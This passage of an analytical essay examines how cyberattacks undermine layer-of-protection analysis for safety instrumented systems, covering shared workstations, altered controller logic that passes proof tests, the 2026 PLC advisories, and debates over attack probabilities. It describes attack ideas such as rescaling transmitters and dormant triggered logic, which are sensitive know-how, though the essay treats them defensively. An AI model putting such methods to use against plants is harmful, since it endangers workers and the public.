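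At the design point, direct attacks account for 45 per cent of the tolerable frequency and attacks through the BPCS for another 32 per cent, which leaves 23 per cent for wear. The hardware must therefore be more than four times as reliable as classical LOPA requires. With *x* at 0.0426, direct attacks would exhaust the tolerable frequency at 0.46 per cent rather than 0.67 per cent. If direct attacks never succeeded, attacks through the BPCS would exhaust it when *x* reached about 13 per cent.

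A fourth transmitter, a triplicated controller or a more frequent proof test changes only p_S. An owner whose SIS is above the limit has to make attacks less likely to succeed or strengthen a layer the intruder cannot reach. If the dike failed one time in 1,000 instead of one in 100, every frequency in the last column of the table of events would fall tenfold and the limit on *s* would rise to 6.7 per cent.

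### What the example assumes about the intruder

The particular percentages deserve little weight. *Cyber LOPA* calculates *b* from an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an intruder must complete. The intruder first takes over a data server between the office and control networks (probability 0.1), then attacks the BPCS either directly (0.03) or through an operator's workstation (0.3). Multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the results gives (0.1 × 0.03) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.033. The paper draws on penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, but it calls several of the values arbitrary and describes the case study as only an illustration.

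The result is also sensitive to those judgements. The paper estimates that a change of 0.001 in *s* changes the required RRF by about 15 per cent when the probabilities are small and by around 80 per cent near the limit. Those figures come from the slope of a curve that bends sharply, so recomputing the RRF can give a larger change. At the design point, raising *s* from 0.003 to 0.004, a difference no penetration test can detect, while leaving *x* unchanged increases the requirement from 500 to nearly 1,400, which moves it from SIL 2 into SIL 3.

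A more basic problem is that the example assumes an intruder who chooses attacks at random. It assumes 100 attacks a year, drawn from everything an intruder might try, of which one in 10,000 is relevant to the overflow. This gives the 0.01 a year in the table of events. The method allows for other choices, and the paper describes random selection as suited to "an attacker with no knowledge about the system". Someone who wants the reactor to overflow would not choose at random. If one attack in 100 were relevant, a perfectly secured SIS would need an RRF of about 245, and the limit on direct attacks would fall from 0.67 to 0.19 per cent.

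The example is also less informative about coordinated attacks than it appears. BPCS breakdowns trigger 64 per cent of the tolerated overflows at the design point, surges, blockages and misaligned valves trigger 33 per cent, and attacks on the BPCS trigger only 3 per cent. Most of the calculated risk therefore comes from ordinary accidents that happen to occur when somebody has already disabled the SIS. In the formula, an ordinary surge is as likely to coincide with a compromised SIS as an attack is to succeed. This is correct only if the compromise lasts, so that it is present with that probability whenever a surge comes. An intruder who disables the SIS for a single night adds a great deal to the risk from attacks but almost nothing to the risk from accidents.

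In a coordinated attack, an intruder who controls both the BPCS and the SIS faces only the operators and the dike. If all 0.01 attacks a year reached that point, harmful overflows would occur 10⁻⁵ times a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. *Cyber LOPA* treats these two layers as independent of the BPCS and the SIS. That assumption is sound for the dike but doubtful for the operators, who learn the level from screens that the intruder controls. If the operators offer no protection, the frequency rises to 10⁻⁴ a year, a hundred times the tolerable value, and the owner could tolerate no more than one attack in 100 taking control of both systems.

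The method's main result still holds. Above a certain probability of successful attack, making the SIS more reliable cannot make the design acceptable. Showing this requires only the accident frequency with the SIS disabled and the frequency the owner will accept. The limit depends on the intruder one assumes.

### Does cutting the link restore independence?

A defender of classical LOPA can answer that the dependence in this model comes from the data link, so the plant should remove the link or secure it fully. The algebra supports this, since with *x* and *y* at zero, J equals *bs* and the compromises of the two systems are independent again. For the reactor, with *s* still at 0.003, the required RRF falls from 500 to about 180. With a link that physically carries data only from the SIS to the BPCS, it falls to about 210, and operators can still see the safety readings. For a plant with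 a two-way link, this is probably cheaper than more than doubling the reliability of the hardware. Removing the link may also reduce *s*, since tampering with its traffic is one of the direct attacks.

The limit on direct attacks rises much less, from 0.67 to 0.86 per cent. Many plants have other routes to the SIS, and an intruder who uses one does not need the link.

The plainest route to both systems is a shared engineering workstation. If technicians program the BPCS and the safety controller from the same computer, an intruder on that computer can reach both, however the controllers are wired. A laptop that the crew carries between the two cabinets gives an intruder the same access, but more slowly. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) remark in *Security-Informed Safety* that the air gap supposed to separate safety systems from the outside world is often a myth, and they expect security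 to challenge the independence of safety barriers. If one supplier provides both systems, a corrupted update or a stolen maintenance account can reach both even if they aren't connected. Shared staff are another route, because one technician's passwords or actions can compromise both systems.

Donnelly and colleagues name five things that an SIS should not share with the BPCS: power supply, cabling, sensors and actuators, logic solver, and memory. They oppose products that merge the two systems to save money, partly because ordinary control software on a shared processor can lock it up or overwrite memory that the safety program needs. Their case for separation is convincing for faults and for attacks that start inside the BPCS. But a plant could separate all five and still give one technician a single password for both systems. They mention dedicated safety staff only as a possible addition,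 and they note that plants do not always keep maintenance and test procedures separate, although they must.

Even slight sharing between the two systems matters in the reactor example. Suppose the link is gone, but an intruder can still compromise both systems at once, with probability *c*, through a shared workstation, supplier or person. If *c* is 0.1 per cent (another invented figure), the chance of losing both systems to an attack is 11 times the product *bs*, and the required RRF rises again from 180 to about 280. With both systems down, the reactor would overflow 2.3×10⁻⁴ times a year, so a *c* of 0.43 per cent would use up the whole allowance even if the hardware were perfect and no other attack worked.

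Cutting the link is therefore worth doing, but it restores independence only against intruders who depended on the link. To claim independence against others, the owner also has to separate the workstations, accounts, suppliers and crews. That is expensive, and a small plant may not have two crews. Chemical Processing's *When the Process Hazard Is the Network* describes the opposite trend, in which safety systems and control networks now rely on shared digital infrastructure.

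An analyst can look for such dependence without estimating these probabilities. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, advises plants to identify hazard scenarios in which the initiating event and all the control barriers are "hackable". In a doctoral thesis, Iaiani works backwards from major accidents to the sets of BPCS and SIS manipulations that would together cause them. Overfilling the example vessel is such a scenario if one workstation serves both systems and the alarm sounds through the BPCS. An intruder who controls that workstation can open the feed, silence the alarm and hold the shut-off valve open. A wall around the vessel, if there is one, is then the only layer the intruder cannot reach over the network.

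## Do tests and diagnostics still tell the truth?

An intruder who loads an altered program into the example vessel's safety controller may need it to stay there until the level next rises. The diagnostics, which run all the time, and the yearly proof test each give the plant a regular chance to find it first. The fifth premise is that both give accurate results. This is a fair assumption for wear, because a rusted valve is still rusted on the day of the test.

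### What the diagnostics can detect

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failures, by rate, that its automatic self-checks detect. The diagnostics on each of the vessel's transmitters miss 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If coverage is 90 per cent, the total dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, of which the diagnostics detect 9×10⁻⁶. If repair takes eight hours, the detected failures add only 7×10⁻⁵ to a transmitter's PFD, while the undetected ones add 4.4×10⁻³.

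That 90 per cent coverage is an average over the ways transmitters fail in service, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose nine in ten dangerous failures upset the electronics in ways the self-checks detect, and the tenth leaves a wrong but plausible reading. An intruder who rescales the transmitter with a handheld device produces a plausible wrong reading every time, so the coverage against that intruder is zero.

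The safety controller has a similar weakness. It regularly checks its stored program against a checksum, a short number calculated from the program, to detect decayed memory. But the engineering software calculates a new checksum whenever anyone loads a new program, so an altered program loaded in the normal way passes the check. Like the comparison between processors in the TRITON attack, this check detects only inconsistencies, so it misses a careful change that leaves everything consistent.

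An intruder can also silence the alarm without touching the transmitter or disabling the self-checks. In a plant where a detected transmitter fault raises an alarm instead of counting as a vote to stop, the crew relies on that alarm to know that a repair is needed. Without it, every dangerous failure stays hidden until the next proof test. The transmitter's PFD rises about tenfold, to 4.3×10⁻², which moves it from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

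### Why the test interval is in the formula

The formula λT/2 contains T because a proof test is supposed to return the channel to a known good state. A fault that the test misses remains in the channel through the following intervals.

For wear, engineers allow for this by splitting the failure rate. If tests reveal a fraction C of the hidden faults and an overhaul every L hours removes the rest, then

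PFD ≈ C·λT/2 + (1 − C)·λL/2

With C at 90 per cent, yearly tests and an overhaul every ten years, one transmitter's PFD is 8.3×10⁻³, nearly double the figure for perfect tests. More frequent testing reduces only the first term. If an intruder changes the controller's program in a way that passes the test, the change falls entirely outside that term, and overhauling the valves and transmitters will not remove it. The change stays until something else reveals it, such as a software upgrade, an investigation or an overfill.

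The vessel needs its stop about once in ten years. Suppose one hidden fault appears at a random time between tests, while an altered program that passes every test stays for ten years. The chance that an ordinary, accidental demand arrives while the stop is disabled is then as follows:

| Time between proof tests | Fault that the test finds | Change that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 63% |
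| Six months | 2.5% | 63% |
| One month | 0.4% | 63% |

Shortening T does not help in the last column. It does help against a cruder program that holds the valve open, because the next test will expose it. Even then, the average hidden time of T/2 is too optimistic. Someone who knows the maintenance schedule can load the program the day after a test and have the full interval, and an intruder who also opens the feed needs only one night. More frequent testing also adds risk if technicians have to bypass the stop or enable write access each time, because an intruder can exploit the bypass or the write access.

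### Response and identity

A proof test of the vessel's stop is a response test, which checks whether the valve closes on command today. Passing is decent evidence that the valve will still close next week, because corrosion is slow. It is much weaker evidence about the controller's program, which can contain an instruction to behave differently next week. An identity test checks whether that program is the one the owner approved.

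Suppose an intruder adds a few lines to the approved program. The controller counts votes correctly until a chosen date, or until a particular value arrives over the data link, and then keeps the solenoid energised at every level. In the June test, the technician raises the transmitter readings to 95 per cent and the valve closes within seconds. The channel passes this test of its response, although comparing its program with the approved one would have revealed the change immediately.

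More response tests are unlikely to find those lines. If the controller stores each level reading as one of 4,096 values, three readings have about 69 billion combinations. Trying one a second would take about 2,200 years, even without varying the dates, messages or order in which readings arrive. Brazendale made the same general point about honest programming errors, but an intruder can deliberately choose a trigger that the technicians never use in their tests.

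Confirming a controller's identity cannot replace testing whether the system responds, because a controller with exactly the right program may be connected to a seized valve. Identity can also be hard to establish. Bloomfield and colleagues say that when digital systems undergo "small" changes, it is tricky to support the claim that a supplied device is equivalent to the one an evaluator examined. On the vessel, changing one digit of the trip setting could make the stop come too late.

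### The 2026 campaign against American controllers

In a recent campaign, intruders altered protective logic in working plants. The FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five other American bodies described the campaign in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026), an advisory published in April 2026 and updated on 22 July. Since at least March, a group linked to Iran had disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run pumps, valves and similar equipment, in local government, water and energy organisations.

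The intruders installed the manufacturers' own programming software on rented servers and connected to badly configured PLCs from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens that were reachable from the internet. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and configuration settings, then changed or deleted parts of the logic, including reusable blocks of code.

At one victim, the FBI found that the intruders had loaded a project file that kept the logic for downstream functions but added instructions overriding those that maintained safe operating limits. In their general account of the campaign, the agencies report that the changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning operators. The intruders also manipulated the data on operator displays. Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial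 loss.

The intruders kept the downstream functions working, which matters for the fifth premise because staff who checked only that the equipment still ran might have noticed nothing wrong. A false display would not have helped them. However, a proof test that pushed the process past its safe limit would probably have exposed the override, because the agencies do not describe logic that waited for a trigger or worked normally during tests. The campaign is therefore good evidence that intruders will disable protective logic and conceal the result, but not that they have defeated a proper proof test.

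The advisory also concerns internet-exposed controllers and does not report that a certified SIS was defeated. Many plants put some shutdown and alarm logic in ordinary controllers, and analysts can take limited credit for it in a LOPA. An analyst who had taken that credit at the affected sites would have been relying on logic that the intruders could delete.

The July version appears to be the latest revision, but in August five of the agencies issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), which does not attribute the activity to a country. It lists Siemens' F-series safety controllers among the targets, which brings the threat closer to a certified SIS. It describes reconnaissance and preparation, in which intruders used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools to read and write controller data. The five agencies mention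 tampering with emergency shutdown systems only as a possible consequence.

The number of victims also grew. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that the attacks changed passwords and network addresses and led to boil-water notices and manual operation. It describes attribution as uncertain, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials only suspect a link to Iran-backed hackers. Staff quickly notice when they are locked out, so these reports add little about hidden changes.

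The most recent account, published on 30 November, is *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a group that moved from defacing operator screens to manipulating safety controls, with targets in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), Unit 42 relied on CISA's reporting for the rewritten safety logic, so its account is not fully independent confirmation of the July advisory.

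Unit 42 did study the group's servers itself. According to IntelFusions, Unit 42 found more than 65, including one in Switzerland that gained software for another industrial system roughly every month between March and June 2026. Unit 42 judged that the intruders probably connected with standard engineering software, so their traffic could look like authorised work. A plant that watches only for unfamiliar tools may therefore not notice when someone replaces a program, so it has to examine the program itself.

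### Comparing, testing and reloading

Engineers who defend testing can answer that the premise fails only when a plant tests only response. A plant can also compare the program with an offline copy, test the whole channel physically and reload the program at intervals, each of which restores part of the premise.

Comparing the controller's program with a known good copy directly tests whether the two are the same, and it can find dormant logic before that logic is triggered. The July advisory tells owners to use the manufacturer's integrity-checking tools and to compare the running program visually with known good logic, including reusable blocks and input and output settings. For the vessel, a technician would read the program back from the controller and compare it with an approved copy kept in a locked cabinet.

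The approved copy may itself be bad. The agencies warn owners to check a backup for malicious logic before restoring it, and an intruder who had used the workstation for a year could have altered the program before anyone made the copy. The computer that reads the program back may also give a false result. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, replaced part of the Siemens programming software so that engineers who inspected an infected controller did not see the added code. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more independent checking of configurations and tighter access to the tools that change them. For the vessel, that could mean a second technician making the comparison on a computer that connects to the plant only during the check, and only to the controller.

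A comparison also misses changes in anything the technician doesn't compare. A transmitter stores its own scaling, and the controller's program runs on firmware, the maker's built-in software. The August advisory recommends checking firmware versions against a trusted backup. This will find an outdated version, but the version number comes from the controller itself, so altered firmware could return the approved number.

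An end-to-end physical test covers much of this. The technician applies pressure at the transmitters' sensing lines, watches the shut-off valve close and confirms that the flow has stopped. The result does not depend on an operator's screen. A rescaled transmitter, an overridden limit or a forced output would each make the test fail. If the technician waits for the alarm to sound, the test will also detect a silenced alarm. Feeding a current into the controller's input terminals instead is quicker, but it does not test the transmitters.

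Dormant logic is the main gap in physical testing. Unannounced tests at irregular times make it harder for an intruder to predict when the channel must work, but the intruder may not need to predict this. If a command over the data link triggers the logic, the stop works until the intruder sends that command. A program could also check for differences between a test and a real overfill. For example, few owners would test the stop by letting hazardous liquid rise past the trip setting with the feed wide open.

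Reloading the approved program removes an alteration even if nobody has detected it. T can then be used again, as the time between reloads instead of the time between tests. Cleansing has a similar effect in Popov's model. In the table above, yearly reloading would cut the 63 per cent to 5 per cent, and monthly reloading to 0.4 per cent. These figures assume that the reloaded copy is clean, that the alteration is in the program and not the firmware, and that the intruder does not come back.

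Each reload also carries ordinary risks, because a technician may load the wrong version and the controller has to accept changes during the work. The crew therefore has to test the response afterwards. The agencies advise turning the controller's physical mode switch back to run after the work to block remote changes. They say owners should check the project file first, because the switch locks in whatever program the controller holds, even a malicious one.

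The three measures cover each other's gaps only if one intruder cannot defeat several of them together. If the vessel's engineering workstation stores the approved copy, reads the program back for comparison and carries out the reload, an intruder on that computer could alter the copy, hide the difference and reinstall the malicious program at every reload. The physical test would still give accurate results, but it would miss malicious logic that had not yet been triggered.

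## Can an attack be given a probability?

The first of the six premises is that the failure rate λ stays stable, so past service is a guide to future service. *Cyber LOPA* uses similar figures for attackers, several of them based on judgement. Engineers disagree about whether there is a better way to estimate these figures, and about whether it matters.

### Attempts, successes and confidence

"The probability of an attack" can mean how often people attempt one, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or an assessor's confidence about either figure. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework that separates these meanings. In this framework, the number of future attacks and the proportion that succeed are quantities that someone could observe afterwards, and probability expresses the assessor's uncertainty about them, given what the assessor knows.

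Suppose the vessel's owner expects 0.001 attempts a year and gives each a 50 per cent chance of success. The owner also thinks the true attempt rate could be ten times higher or lower.

The frequency of attempts has the same unit as λ but little else in common with it, because it depends on what people outside the plant want and know. A war or a dismissed technician can change it without any change to the vessel. The chance that an attempt succeeds is more like λ, because it depends largely on the equipment, engineers can test it by trying to break in, and it stays the same as long as neither the equipment nor the method changes. Strictly, it resembles a PFD more than a failure rate, since it is a chance of failure per attempt. It also applies only to the method tested, so if guessing a password works once in a million tries, that figure does not cover an attacker with a stolen password,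 who may succeed every time.

The factor of ten reflects what the assessor knows, so a single intelligence report could change it overnight. Reliability engineers also have a confidence interval around λ, but they narrow it by observing more equipment for longer.

Multiplying the owner's first two figures gives 5×10⁻⁴ successful attacks a year, which looks like another failure rate. But the number of attempts is a less reliable figure than the chance of success. The owner's 50 per cent chance of success can be too low by at most a factor of two, because no probability exceeds 1, while the number of attempts could be too low by any factor.

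### Causes that multiply and rates that move

In June 2015, members of a mailing list on system safety argued about how much safety and security differ. Bertrand Ricque, an engineer at the French company Sagem, called safety a roughly two-dimensional problem of probability and consequence, both usually stable over a system's life. He thought security had more dimensions. Ladkin replied that an analyst works out the consequences of an event in the same way whether it happens by chance or on purpose.

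In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, Peter Bishop (2015), chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, accepted Ladkin's point about consequences but named two differences in the causes. Conventional safety analysis deals with a fairly static set of causes, such as equipment and power failures, but people keep inventing new attacks on the same system. The likelihood of deliberate causes also varies and is hard to quantify, whereas that of random causes is fairly constant.

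Bishop's second point undermines the usual way of estimating a rate from a period without events. Suppose a thousand plants like the vessel's run for ten years without an attack on a safety controller. If the attack rate were constant, an engineer could say with 70 per cent confidence, the level IEC requires for failure rates, that it was below 1.2×10⁻⁴ a year. A limit calculated this way would be useful for predicting failures of worn transmitters in the eleventh year, but for attacks it describes only the first ten. If someone publishes a working attack method in January and intruders try it on one plant in a hundred by December, that year's rate is more than 80 times the limit.

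Wear also affects equipment one unit at a time, so a company with a thousand transmitters like the vessel's has its nine or so dangerous failures spread over the year. Suppose instead that there is a 0.9 per cent chance each year that intruders acquire a method that works on this model and use it on all thousand. The average is again nine failures a year, but the company has a 64 per cent chance of having none in fifty years, and if the attack does happen, it loses every transmitter in the same year.

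Braband, a railway safety engineer at Siemens, concludes in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) that the probabilistic approach "does not really apply to IT security". Braband points out that a newly discovered vulnerability can change the risk immediately, and that targeted attacks do not occur at random. A business may reasonably act on a subjective probability, but a safety authority will find one hard to accept when it has to approve a railway signalling system on which lives depend.

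Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, identifies when a frequency stops being useful. At first, nobody knows that a vulnerability exists. Then someone discovers it, and later works out which system state makes it dangerous but can't yet bring that state about. Up to this point, the flaw causes harm only as often as ordinary operation triggers it, so a frequency makes sense. Next, someone develops a working exploit, and finally someone installs it in the system. From then on, the outcome depends on whether a person with enough skill and access decides to act, and Ladkin considers "probability" the wrong engineering term for that decision. The vessel's message bug could go from a known weakness to a working exploit in an afternoon, since sending a long message takes little skill.

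Ladkin would rate a security risk by how far the vulnerability has advanced through these stages and how severe the harm would be. The rating would also include whether the attack modifies the system and whether it needs a person to trigger it. From this, the owner can see which obstacles remain between the message bug and an overfill, but not whether to spend money next on guarding the data link or on a second shut-off valve.

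### A change within one service life

The 19 August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers is evidence that such changes happen while equipment is in use. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, the intruders found exposed controllers through internet scanning services and used AI to write scripts built around a freely available software library. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools and helps intruders adapt to defensive measures.

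A plant that installed one of the listed safety controllers in 2016 had no experience of AI-written exploits to include in its assessment, and it may still be using the controller in 2040. Failure data from the controller's first decade would not have shown this change in the threat, because it happened outside the plant.

The advisory doesn't count attempts over time, so it can support a claim about whether their rate is rising or falling, but not about how high it is. The agencies describe a "high-probability attack scenario" for inadequately protected controllers but give no number. Scripts that are easier to produce add much less danger for a controller that intruders cannot reach from the internet.

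### Attackers who respond to the estimate

Terrorism analysts have had the same dispute. Rios and Rios Insua recount that Ezell and colleagues defended the use of event trees and other conventional methods, while Cox and Brown criticised it. Ezell and colleagues multiplied the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. They saw no fundamental difference between judging these probabilities and judging those of natural or engineered systems.

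Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to a risk assessment. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker chooses the third, so publishing the ranking has made it wrong. A different attacker might try whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would prove correct, even a randomly generated one.

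Secrecy does not remove the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another example, a defender has to protect two targets against an attack that would kill a million people. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success on target A and 60 per cent on target B. Protecting one target heavily reduces the deaths there to 100,000, while spreading the same budget over both reduces the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and picks the more promising one.

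A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends protecting it heavily. Under these assumptions, the expected number of deaths depends on what the attacker can learn beforehand.

| What the attacker can learn before choosing | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

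(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work.) For a defender who does not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means protecting both targets. The defender has to consider what an attacker might find out, but does not need a single probability for each target.

Past success rates can also mislead. Brown and Cox construct a hypothetical record of about two thousand attacks by two groups, one better trained than the other.

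| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who has only the last row will strengthen the defences against A. But B works about twice as often as A for both groups. It looks harder only because the less capable attackers usually chose it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, more attacks will succeed. An estimate of the chance of success is therefore sound only for a stated kind of attacker.

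Brown and Cox's argument is weaker against probability in general than against the conventional formula, because the example with two targets itself relies on the 30 and 60 per cent chances of success. They reject using the defender's information alone to calculate a single probability for what the attacker will choose.

### What numbers can still do

An owner with a fixed budget has to choose between a second valve, better protection for the data link and more frequent reloading of the controller's program. An owner who refuses to estimate anything still has to compare these options, and will do so by habit or by deferring to whoever argues best.

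Some methods try to account for how attackers respond to defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, propose a way to estimate likelihood in which adversaries change their preferences as defences improve. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* compares conventional probabilistic risk analysis with models of the attacker's decisions. It finds that the models help divide the complex judgement of predicting those decisions into smaller ones. An owner still has to make assumptions about the attacker's aims and knowledge, but can see how the result changes with them.

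Netkachov and colleagues offer a simpler defence of calculation. They accept that the likelihood of an attack may be unknowable, and that even a correct figure would go out of date, but argue that an analyst can still repeat the calculation over a range of plausible attack rates to see which decisions depend on the rate.

In one version of the simulated power grid, each protection device had one channel and the attacks were stealthy. The intruder picked a substation at random and tried to get through its firewall before an intrusion-detection system intervened. A successful intruder reset a device to trip at 10 per cent above the load at that moment. The device behaved normally until the power flow shifted, then disconnected equipment that was not overloaded. The table shows power delivered as a percentage of the maximum.

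| Attacks | Inspections | Power delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.45 |
| Yearly | None | 96.81 |
| Monthly | None | 71.85 |
| Weekly | None | 21.80 |
| Weekly | Yearly | 76.53 |
| Weekly | Monthly | 96.92 |
| Weekly | Weekly | 98.00 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the attack rate when there are no inspections, but with monthly inspections even weekly attacks worsen it by only 1.5 percentage points. A grid operator could therefore choose monthly inspections without settling whether to expect one attack a year or fifty. Netkachov and colleagues assume that every inspection restores every device, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

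They then asked whether a cruder model could replace the detailed model of this attack, so that analysts could estimate losses from attack methods nobody has seen yet. The cruder model, which they also used to compare one-channel and two-channel devices, ignores the trip settings and makes a compromised device fail more often. With weekly attacks and monthly inspections, it gave 97.72 per cent of maximum power, against 96.92 per cent for the detailed model, a difference they call negligible.

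That agreement is less impressive beside the 98.45 per cent delivered without attacks. The loss was 0.73 points in the cruder model and 1.53 in the detailed one, so the cruder model missed about half the damage. With yearly inspections, delivery was 92.26 per cent in the cruder model and 76.53 per cent in the detailed one. With no inspections, it was 79.12 and 21.80 per cent. Netkachov and colleagues had also tried a tenfold increase in the failure rate, seen almost no effect and moved to the thousandfold increase. They suspect that no single abstract model will suit every attack, and the figures in their table support this.

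The assumed type of attacker can matter as much as the attack rate. With two-channel devices and no inspections, attacks on the generators' devices caused a greater loss of power than attacks on the lines' devices when intruders compromised one channel at a time, but a smaller loss when they compromised both together. An operator who varied only the attack rate in the analysis could have protected the wrong equipment.

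### Adding a security grade to the SIL

Researchers at Gdańsk University of Technology keep the failure calculation and add a separate security grade. Kosmowski (2020) outlines the method in *Systems engineering approach to functional safety and cyber security*. The analyst first finds the SIL that a safety function needs, then uses a probabilistic model that includes common-cause failures to determine which SIL the hardware achieves. Finally, the analyst checks that result against the security assurance level (SAL) of the part of the control system where the function runs.

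*Designing Control and Protection Systems with Regard to Integrated Functional Safety* (Śliwiński and Piesik, 2021) includes a safety function with paired transmitters, a controller and a shut-off valve, all tested yearly. Its PFD is 5.6×10⁻⁴ with β at 5 per cent and 6.4×10⁻⁴ with β at 10 per cent, both within SIL 3. A second system, with β at 2 per cent, has a PFD of 9.7×10⁻⁴, just inside the SIL 3 limit. The calculations use failure rates, test intervals and β, none of which describes an attacker.

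The SAL comes from a table of severity against "probability and/or frequency of a cyber-attack". For critical consequences, a low likelihood of attack leads to SAL 2, a medium one to SAL 3, and a high one to SAL 4. Keeping the two grades separate is sensible, because an invented attack rate cannot then distort the PFD. But the assessor must still describe the unknown attack rate as low, medium or high, and changing "low" to "medium" raises the requirement by a whole level.

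Śliwiński and Piesik use a similar table for SIL. For critical consequences, it assigns SIL 2, 3 and 4 to low, medium and high frequencies of failure. The resemblance makes it easy to mistake SAL 3 for the security equivalent of SIL 3.

### Describing the attacker

The four SALs in the Gdańsk method follow the security levels (SL) of the IEC 62443 standards, which describe the attackers that the protection should withstand. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) gives the definitions.

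| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Few | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

Engineers divide the plant into zones and treat the connections between them separately. They give each zone its own security level for each of seven requirements, which include control over who may use the system, the integrity of its programs and the confidentiality of its data. The vessel's safety controller might need SL 3 for integrity but only SL 1 for confidentiality, because nobody gains much from knowing the liquid level.

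SL 3 does not correspond to SIL 3. SIL 3 limits how often a function may fail on demand, whereas SL 3 is defined by a type of attacker, one with moderate resources and specialised skills, and sets no limit on how often such people attack or succeed.

A 2015 draft of IEC 62443-3-2 proposed a way to link security levels (SLs) to risk reduction. Assessors would score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the scores and divide the product by 4, the draft's value for tolerable risk. They would then subtract 0.25, round down and cap the result at 4 to get the level. A "likely" attack (4) with "major" impact (4) would score 16 and need SL 3. With "critical" impact (5), it would score 20 and need SL 4.

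The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. Braband objects that the scores only rank categories. "Likely" ranks above "unlikely", but the scores don't measure by how much, so multiplying them is meaningless. The draft also converted a description of attackers into an amount of risk reduction without explaining how the two were related. Braband calls the method dangerous because its apparent accuracy lets users avoid thinking about security.

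Severity alone does not determine the security level either, because the required strength of protection also depends on exposure. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, show this with an aviation scheme that grades a protective function by how many steps it lowers the likelihood of an attack. A function gets a low grade if it lowers the likelihood of an already extremely unlikely catastrophic attack by one step, while a less severe but frequent attack may call for a reduction of three steps and so a high grade. Blanquart and colleagues do think that a more critical system needs more assurance that its protection works as intended.

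By the same reasoning, a vessel with a SIL 1 stop and a remote maintenance connection might need SL 3, while one with a SIL 3 stop made of relays in a locked room might need much less. Braband argues that every safety-related system should still meet at least SL 1, which covers the mistakes and misuse that safety engineers already consider.

Braband also describes a German railway standard that scores attackers without estimating how often they attack. Assessors rate the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4. An attacker with medium resources and knowledge of the particular system scores 3 on each, which gives a provisional SL 3. The assessors may lower the level by one if the attacker has to come to the site, would leave enough evidence to be identified, or could do only limited harm to safety, but by no more than one even if all three apply. The *Security Guideline* (2023) for European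 railways, by EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA, also tabulates attackers' knowledge and resources.

Assessors using the German standard consider a realistic attacker, and deciding who is realistic is still partly a judgement about likelihood. A safety authority can discuss that judgement, for example by asking why the vessel's owner has excluded an insider with a maintenance password, but it would struggle to ask anything useful about an attack rate of 0.001 a year.

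Attacker descriptions also become outdated. If AI-written scripts let people with generic skills do work that used to need a specialist, an owner who chose SL 2 in 2016 may now face methods that were once typical of SL 3. The owner then has to reconsider which attacker to protect against, even though the SL definitions haven't changed.

### Assuming that the attack succeeds

The remaining approach is to set the attack's chance of success to 1 and design for the consequences. In the 2015 exchange, Ladkin proposed the analytical step behind this approach, which is to assume that the attacker's action happens and trace its effects through the same causal model that the safety analysts use. Brown and Cox report that the American military assesses infrastructure in a similar way, by asking how operators would cope with the worst attack that an adversary's capabilities allow.

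For the vessel, the analyst might start by assuming that an intruder controls the BPCS, the engineering workstation and the safety controller. The feed and the shut-off valve stay open, and the screens show a normal level. Some safeguards could still help because the intruder cannot reprogram them. An overflow pipe to a sufficiently large tank would contain the liquid, as would a mechanical float that closes a separate valve. A smaller feed pump might give an operator on a regular round time to see the real level on a sight glass.

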